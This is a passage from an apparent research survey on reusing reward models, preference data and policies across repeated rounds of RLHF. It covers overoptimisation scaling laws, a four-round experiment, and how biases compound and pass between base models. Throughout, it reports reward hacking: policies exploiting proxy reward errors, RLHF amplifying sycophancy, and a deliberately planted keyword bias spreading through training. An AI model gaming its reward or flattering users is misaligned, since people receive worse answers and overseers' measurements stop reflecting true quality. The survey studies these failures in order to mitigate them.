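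Voting doesn't help with an error the model makes every time, and a model that has learned a bad behavior may also fail to detect it when acting as the judge. If the judge is always the latest policy, every policy update also changes the reward, even if nobody records it as a reward update.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek reused examples from V3's supervised fine-tuning data to train its next major model on tasks other than reasoning. The report also acknowledges that some of the web pages used to pretrain V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Indirect learning of this kind could start a hidden feedback loop between companies. DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately added these answers in the final phase of pretraining.

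### What the labs disclose

The table compares these accounts. "Not disclosed" means the lab's description of its reward training doesn't give the information, though the lab may follow the practice. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the lab has published the information.

| Lab and source | Component reused | Version named | Audit disclosed | Replacement or retirement disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
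| OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues | One reward model for three sizes of policy | By size only | Accuracy on labellers absent from training | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | Earlier comparisons | By training data only | Split-data test and researchers' own comparisons | New reward model each round; retirement not disclosed |
| Meta, *Llama 2* | Earlier and public comparisons; answers from older policies | Policies only | 1,000 test comparisons per batch | Updated with new batches; retirement not disclosed |
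| Meta, Nie and colleagues | All earlier comparisons | Yes, by date | Accuracy by batch, style checks, 65% limit | New dated versions; retirement not disclosed |
| MiniMax, *MiniMax-M1* | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Human-labelled tests and monitoring of length | Recalibration during the run; retirement not disclosed |
| NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Nano* and later reports | Preference data, judge recipe, length adjustment | Yes, one by date | Two public benchmarks and an internal test set | New judges for later models; retirement not established |
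| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1* | V3's fine-tuning examples | The judge is V3 | RewardBench scores | Not established |

Anthropic, Meta and MiniMax all explain why they updated a reward model, but not what they did with the models and answers that the old one had already influenced. Most of the audits in the table measure accuracy. Only some labs describe looking directly for a consistent bias, as Meta did with emojis and MiniMax with length. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described faulty rewards when explaining particular incidents, but these accounts appear only after someone has noticed a problem.

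Outsiders can check even less of the preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The proportion of human to AI preference data used to train the latest models is also unknown.

AI developers appear to have become less transparent about their models in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard for AI developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the organisers made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy, and that the 13 companies scored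 included new additions such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. An overall score covers too many subjects to show how much a company discloses about its reward models or preference data.

A lab can also stop publishing such details. Meta's account of Llama 2 is one of the fullest descriptions of repeated reward model updates, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the company released no technical report for Llama 4.

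## An experiment on four rounds of reward model training

AI labs often change their preference data, reward model and policy together, so their technical reports rarely show which kinds of reuse help and which do harm. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these choices separately in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained small models over four rounds and varied what they carried over from each round to the next. Their method builds on a 2022 OpenAI experiment that measured overoptimisation in a single round.

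### Overoptimisation in a single round

A policy usually improves at first when it trains against an imperfect reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long the improvement lasts. Checking every stage of training with human labellers would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

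The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It depended on the distance $d$ between the trained policy and the starting policy, which Gao and colleagues defined as the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the relationship was:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers:

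$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)$$

Here $R$ is the gold score, which is 0 for the starting policy. The $\alpha$ coefficients measure the initial benefit of optimisation, and the $\beta$ coefficients measure how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty.

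Suppose $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is 0.4. The gold score then peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1}$, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20 nats. At this point the policy has gained 1.8 points. By a distance of 12.2, or 148 nats, it has lost the whole gain.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

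*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted those results about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. A similar gap between proxy and truth appeared when Meta compared successive versions of its character model with real people. Human evaluators preferred the newer version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while Nie and colleagues report reward model figures of 53.6% to 57.6%.

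Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if a lab covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then covers $d/k$, and the gains sum to:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log k)$$

The extra gain is $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The $\alpha$ term does not change. Gao and colleagues link the $\alpha$ term to noise in the proxy's scores, and the $\beta$ term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Retraining should therefore help with unfamiliar answers but do little about noise in the scores of ordinary ones. They left this prediction for others to test.

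### How the four-round experiment worked

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating training from human feedback. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy answers 1,000 preference prompts, and the gold model labels the better answers. In the first round, the answers come from the SFT model.
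2. The researchers combine the new comparisons with earlier ones, or leave the earlier ones out, and train a proxy reward model.
3. They choose whether the new proxy provides the reward alone or together with proxies from earlier rounds.
4. They choose a starting policy and train it for 6,000 steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Every 300 steps, the researchers used the proxy and the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds because runs with identical settings can give quite different results. For each seed and configuration, four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the final scoring by the gold model. Compute requirements like these make it hard to run such a comparison at the scale of a commercial assistant.

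The researchers compared these ways of carrying components over:

| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Use only the newest batch; take equal samples from every batch; pool everything |
| Reward models | Use only the newest; average the scores of all of them; take the lowest score; average their weights |
| Policy | Restart from the SFT model; continue from the last policy; blend the last policy's weights with those of its starting point |

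These options correspond to three of the ways a fault can pass between runs: through old preference data, an old reward checkpoint or an earlier policy. To isolate each choice, the researchers held the other two fixed. For example, when they compared ways of combining data, every policy restarted from the SFT model and trained against only the newest reward model.

### Pooling all the preference data worked best

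Every method of handling the data improved on a single round. With one round of training, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model, and it fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. The methods already ranked in the same order in the second round.

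Equal sampling did slightly better than using only the newest batch but worse than pooling. Allowing the sample to include the same prompt more than once made little difference.

This is good evidence that old preference data can be worth keeping, but part of the benefit probably comes from simply having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset drew on four times as many labelled prompts as the newest batch. If each prompt gave one comparison, the first reward model was also trained on fewer than the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed to do much better than guessing. Anthropic's earlier experiment compared datasets of equal size, so it was a cleaner test of whether fresh comparisons help.

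The gains shrank over successive rounds and levelled off after about three. In the pooled runs, the proxy's average score moved closer to the gold model's each round, which left less to correct. But averages can hide disagreement over the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of scores using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. On that measure, the mismatch grew again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, and it grew fastest in the first round.

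They also point out that the process may not converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from a policy optimised against it produces the same reward model. A small change in the reward can produce a large change in the policy, so the usual mathematical guarantee of reaching a stable reward model does not apply.

More recent work gives a formula for how much a given amount of preference data can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain is roughly proportional to:

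$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In the formula, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The formula comes from a simplified model. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Once $K$ is larger than $\log M$, moving further doesn't improve true quality. Only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.9 to 8.3 and the attainable gain by about 10%. These figures leave out the formula's constants, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so they don't directly give a limit for a real run.

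The formula also assumes that nobody used earlier labels to decide which answers to compare. In repeated training, the newest comparisons are between answers from a policy that earlier labels have already improved. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons could therefore be more useful than 4,000 comparisons all collected at the start.

A lab that can't afford new labels may still be able to get more out of its old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model on the existing comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to produce. In an illustrative example, the corrected reward model let the policy keep improving where ordinary training had stalled. The adjustment depends on the old data containing some answers like the new ones, so it can't correct for behaviour unlike anything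 the labellers saw.

### Old reward models added little at small scale

Keeping old reward models takes less compute than retraining on a growing dataset, and it might preserve much of the same information. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds, and also merging their weights into one model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method did much better than the newest model alone, though merging weights had a small advantage at intermediate distances. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had also found little benefit from averaging scores in its single-round tests.

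Averaging the scores worked much better with the larger, 160-million-parameter reward models, as did the more cautious method of giving each answer the lowest score any reward model assigned it. By the fourth round, both methods came close to the results from pooled data. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger reward models were tiny by commercial standards. Scoring with several reward models also takes more memory and computing time during training, because each one has to score every answer.

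An old checkpoint can also help a team find mistakes in the new one. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) use the change in scores between two successive reward models to estimate which answers the reward model overrates. If an answer's score drops after retraining, the earlier score was probably too high, and similar answers may be overrated too. They tested a correction based on this with a 1-billion-parameter policy. On 817 questions, an AI judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the standard policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. When the correction used the simulated labeller's real preferences instead of an estimate, the corrected policy won 440 to 256.

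### Restarting the policy was safest

The choice of starting policy had the largest effect on whether a run could recover from a bad round. Policies that restarted from the SFT model overoptimised less and reached higher gold scores. Policies that continued from the previous round started the new round already far from the SFT model and kept their earlier errors.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the answers becoming less varied after so much training. When a policy produces nearly the same answer every time, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. Runs that used the same sampling of preference data but restarted from the SFT model improved in every round,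 so the data alone can't explain the failure.

Blending weights was a middle course. On average, the blended policies improved steadily and benefited from a larger reward model. But blending could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely, and it did not fully catch up with restarting within four rounds.

Gao and colleagues' prediction assumed a policy that continues from round to round and covers a short distance in each. This experiment does not match those assumptions very closely, because Wolf and colleagues trained each policy for long enough to overoptimise. That may be why continuing the same policy did so badly. A lab that stopped each round near the peak of the gold score might be able to continue safely, but without a gold model it would have to estimate where the peak was.

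Restarting also discards everything the previous policy learned during reinforcement learning, so the new policy has to relearn the useful parts. The new policy still benefits indirectly from the earlier rounds, because the reward model has been trained on preference data that includes answers from the earlier policies.

### How a small bias can compound

Some algebra shows why the starting policy matters even when no single run goes badly wrong. The following calculation is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. It begins with a standard result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines. If training finds the exact optimum of the reward minus the KL penalty, the new policy is:

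$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows with the reward.

Now take the reward model that adds an unwanted bonus $b$ to any answer with bullet points. Suppose that answers with and without bullet points have the same range of quality. The bonus then multiplies the odds of bullet points by a fixed amount:

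$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{new}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{old}}}\; e^{\,b/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the shares of answers with bullet points before and after training. If $b$ equals $\beta$, the odds grow by a factor of $e$, or 2.72. A policy that used bullet points in 1% of its answers will then use them in 2.7%, a change few people would notice.

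If the company trains three assistants in a row with the same reward model, and each run uses the last assistant as its reference model, the factor applies three times. The odds grow by $e^3$, or about 20, and the share reaches 17%. If every run uses the original policy as its reference, the factor applies only once:

| Runs completed | Reference is the last policy | Reference is the original policy |
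|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2.7% |

Three runs that each use the previous policy as their reference have the same optimum as a single run with a KL penalty one-third as strong. Because each assistant stays close to the one before it, the company may believe it has tightly limited drift, even though the total distance from the original keeps growing.

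Repairing the reward model after the third run sets $b$ to zero, which does not change the odds. A company that continues from the last policy stays at 17%, while one that restarts from the original policy returns to 1%.

Each run also multiplies the odds of behaviour that the reward model is right to favour, such as clear explanations. This is a good reason to continue from the last policy, because restarting removes the accumulated improvement along with the accumulated bias.

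Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of the single-run result that doesn't assume the two groups of answers are equally good. A habit becomes more common when the answers that show it have a higher average value of $\exp(r/\beta)$ than the answers that don't. Because of the exponential, a few answers with extremely high scores can make the habit more common even if it lowers the score on average.

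Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism rather than predict results. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem outside reinforcement learning, in repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. When the policy from one round becomes the reference model for the next, any bias it picked up from noisy labels becomes part of the next objective and may grow.

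### Faults in the labels themselves

The main limit of Wolf and colleagues' experiment is that the same gold model supplied the labels in every round and also measured the results. An old label was therefore as trustworthy as a new one, and pooling could only add correct information. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in their method, which captures the difference between a reward model and its labels but not between the labels and what people want.

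In a real company, the old labels may be faulty. Suppose the first of four equal batches came from labellers who had misread their instructions and rewarded flattery. Using only the newest batch would exclude those labels. Pooling would keep them as a quarter of the training data, and although restarting from the SFT model would remove the flattery from the policy's weights, training against the reward model could bring it back. The experiment could not have detected this weakness in its best strategy. Nie and colleagues attributed the continuing usefulness of old data for Meta's character models to labelling guidelines that had hardly changed, which fits this reading.

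In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. The AI judge that labelled the answers preferred the better ones and did not favour the keyword. But the labels did not record why it preferred an answer, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well.

Hahm and colleagues then ran several rounds with pooled data, restarting from the initial policy each time, the combination that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword still spread rapidly in the early rounds. It became less of a problem later, partly because so many of the new comparisons had the keyword in both answers, but the answers also improved more slowly by then. Other models that had no such association also began to use the keyword more when the researchers trained them on the original preference dataset.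 A small proportion of biased comparisons was enough to cause the effect in a reward model. The researchers built in the association deliberately and say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training.

The other risk is that retraining may strengthen an error. Gauthier and colleagues show mathematically that a policy that exploits a reward model's blind spots can shape the next round of training data in a way that reinforces the same mistakes. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were also far smaller than their gold model, yet they became more accurate from round to round. The difference may be due to the data, since the reward model in Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation learned from only the 50 most recent samples, while Wolf and colleagues' best runs kept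 every comparison they had collected.

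## How the underlying base model limits reuse

The policies in the four-round experiment all came from the same small base model. AI companies sometimes replace their base models, and must then decide whether to keep a reward model made for the old one. Recent experiments show that a reward model with an excellent benchmark score can be a poor choice for training a policy that comes from a different base model. Researchers have also measured how much new preference data it takes to weaken the preferences that a reward model inherits from its base.

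### High scores and poor training results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones and earns a point for scoring the good answer highest, so guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, a precaution against the contamination that affected the first RewardBench.

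The team first used 113 reward models only to choose among finished answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven public tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, so it is reasonable to choose a reward model with a high score for this purpose.

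Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tests. A version the institute had trained on Tulu's preference data with direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3. The table compares the PPO runs.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with preference data that matched the policy's prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
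| Two built on Tulu, with preference data from another source | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu that scored poorly, made with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the top benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at picking answers. But training with it left the policy's score at 54.5, almost where it started. Training with a reward model built on Tulu, which scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, raised the policy's score to 60.2.

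Three of these reward models differed only in their starting point. One started from Llama Instruct and two from Tulu, all with the same preference data and main settings. The Llama version scored about 10 points higher on the benchmark than the Tulu versions, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for theirs.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta and the Allen Institute trained them differently afterward. A company could therefore run into this problem without pretraining a new model, by redoing its supervised fine-tuning and keeping the old reward model.

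Malik and colleagues advise teams to "take the recipe" of a successful reward model instead of its checkpoint, by training a new reward model on their own model with the same data and settings. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap between the two approaches. The experiments used only one policy, and they excluded reward models with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, because these are complicated to combine with the policy.

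Training can still be useful when the reward model and the policy come from different base models. NVIDIA, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Nano against a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen. However, that judge wrote out its reasoning before giving scores, unlike the reward models in the PPO runs.

NVIDIA has also found that benchmark scores do not reliably predict training results. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of Nemotron-Cascade 2, it built reward models ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. Policies trained against the smallest tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. A higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to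 a better ArenaHard result, and the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

### Why one reward model suits some policies better than others

A benchmark measures whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. Training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the policy actually tends to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance:

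$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy $\pi$ writes independently to the same prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. Suppose a reward model scores rude answers near 0 and polite answers between 0.80 and 0.82. An early policy that is often rude gets a clear signal from it. A later policy that is always polite gets almost none, even if the reward model ranks every polite answer correctly.

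Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its former value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward with a higher variance sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward did.

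Low variance could explain the weak results with the Llama-based reward models, but there are other possible explanations, such as reward models responding to the style of particular language models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that reward models ranked the answers of their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did.

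Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar sensitivity by a different method. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how much more likely the answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Fein and colleagues warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of the base model they share. Inflated rewards alone can't explain the gains in the PPO experiment, because the nine tests measured performance separately from the reward.

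### Preferences that come from pretraining

Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology to measure the preferences that reward models inherit. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom". Another covers communion, or relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "friends". They had their ten reward models score these words as one-word answers to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst.

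Llama-based reward models leaned more towards agency words, and Gemma-based ones more towards communion words. These leanings reversed for the "worst" questions, so the reward models were not just favouring familiar words. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based reward model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based one.

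To look for the source of these differences, the researchers compared the base models directly. They started from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

This formula applies to any two language models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, even if neither was derived from the other. It gives the reward that would have turned $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank.

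Used directly, the formula gives extreme values to words that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each word by its average probability:

$$s(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the word under Gemma and Llama. A word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 60% under Llama has a score of 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. A word with probabilities of one and six in a million has the same ratio but a score close to zero.

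In all 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models compared, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally widened with model size. Moving to a larger model from the same family may therefore strengthen an inherited preference.

### How much preference data it takes to reduce them

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing.

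In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. A reward model built on Qwen leaned further towards communion than the one built on Gemma, and even 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others.

A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of a public reward model trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Its developers chose a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which might also preserve the base model's preferences. The researchers did not isolate the effect of that method, and the reward models they trained themselves were small.

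Preference data can introduce faults of its own. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same type of reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 of the reward models and absent for five. The researchers defined memorisation as the difference in how confidently the two groups chose the right answer:

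$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid \text{included}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid \text{held out}\,]$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. If the reward models give $y^+$ a 95% probability after training on a comparison but only 55% without training on it, the memorisation score is 0.40.

One of the datasets, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models. Reward models trained on it learned which of these models people usually preferred, and memorised the cases where a less popular model won. On the other dataset, Community, they memorised comparisons from people who joined in a second wave of recruitment. Which model wrote an answer and when a person was recruited tell us little about what makes an answer good. The reward models also learned general preferences for long answers and for complying with requests, and had to memorise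 many of the exceptions, such as justified refusals.

These results are associations, and five held-out tests per comparison give a rough estimate. The main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results also reveal a weakness in reusing a training recipe, because a new reward model trained on old comparisons may learn to recognise the styles of language models that the company no longer uses.

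### Biases in five recent reward models

Newer reward models still have familiar biases. Fein and colleagues tested four strong recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a language model that predates the current generation of chatbots. Three of the recent ones came from the AI company Skywork, which trained them in much the same way on different base models. The biases involving answer position and model style had not previously been described in reward models.

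| Bias | What the tests found | Result of a simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Reduced |
| Overconfidence | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt | Reduced |
| Agreement with the user | Reward models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | Reduced only at a cost, such as less agreement with users who were right |
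| Answer position | The choice of answer varied with its place in a list, by 2% to 28% | Reduced for three models |
| Model style | Scores depended partly on which language model an answer resembled | Too complex for this method |

For each school mathematics problem, the length test compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a long one averaging 477. Several newer reward models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had used data selected to remove the old preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A team that reuses an old length penalty with one of these reward models could therefore penalise long answers twice.

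The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from an answer before giving a score. To find the direction that represents doubt, for example, the researchers average the activations for hesitant answers, subtract the average for direct answers and scale the result to length one. They then remove that direction from the activations for every new answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

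Here, $h$ is the original list of activations, $p$ is the direction found, $p^{\top}h$ measures how much of that direction is present, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, usually 1. The method needs little labelled data and no retraining. Correcting for length, position and uncertainty together lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A correction that helps one reward model can harm another. One test measured the correlation between each reward model's preferred statement of confidence (low, medium or high) and its actual accuracy. Correcting at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model of the same size. A team that changes base models therefore has to tune the correction again.

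The agreement test used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without a hint from the user. Of Skywork's two larger models, the one built on Qwen endorsed the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases, and the one built on Llama did so in 31%. The Allen Institute's reward model, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, did so in 58%. The base model therefore explains only part of the difference, and the choice of preference data and training method can matter more.

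A general benchmark can also miss social biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and examined five in depth. The model with the cleanest results on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. The direction of the bias also differed between reward models, so a correction designed for one could worsen the bias in another.

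### Why several reward models can make the same mistake

Combining reward models can compensate for the faults of any single one, but it helps less when they share a base model. To study this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an earlier language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and their sample of the pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from every copy, again changing only the seed.

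All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They differed more when the researchers used one to choose the best of many answers and scored its choice with the others. Reward models built from the same pretrained copy as the one that chose the answer scored it higher than the rest did, because they shared some of its errors. Shared errors also weaken Anthropic's split-data test. Anthropic built both of its reward models on the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate how much the policy was exploiting errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out.

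Averaging five reward models built from different pretrained copies of the base model gave the best results. On Reddit posts, the summaries they selected beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models built from the same copy and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Some errors were common to all five reward models in the ensemble. In one preference dataset, about 8% of the answers were in list format, but after training against the averaged reward, roughly half of the policy's answers were. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length. All five models gave higher scores to these changes, so averaging their scores didn't correct the errors.

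A standard formula shows how shared errors limit averaging. If $n$ reward models each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, the error variance of their average is:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 52% of a single model's. Averaging 100 reduces it to 40.6%, and no number of models can bring it below 40%. Averaging reward models from successive training rounds is limited in the same way if their errors are correlated.

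*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a related result for policies trained against the average of several reward models. Adding more reward models brings the policy closer to the one the true reward would produce if their errors are unbiased, but the exploitation persists if they share errors. The paper also shows that the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with the inverse of the KL penalty's strength. A shared error that does little damage under a strong penalty could therefore do much more after a team loosens it.

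The problem also affects AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different random seeds. The average between different models in the same group was 0.24. Choosing judges from different model families did not consistently make their errors more diverse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. Switching to better models may therefore not remove shared errors. A team that wants independent judges has to measure how often their mistakes coincide, because a different model name is weak evidence of independence.

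### Matching the policy without copying its biases

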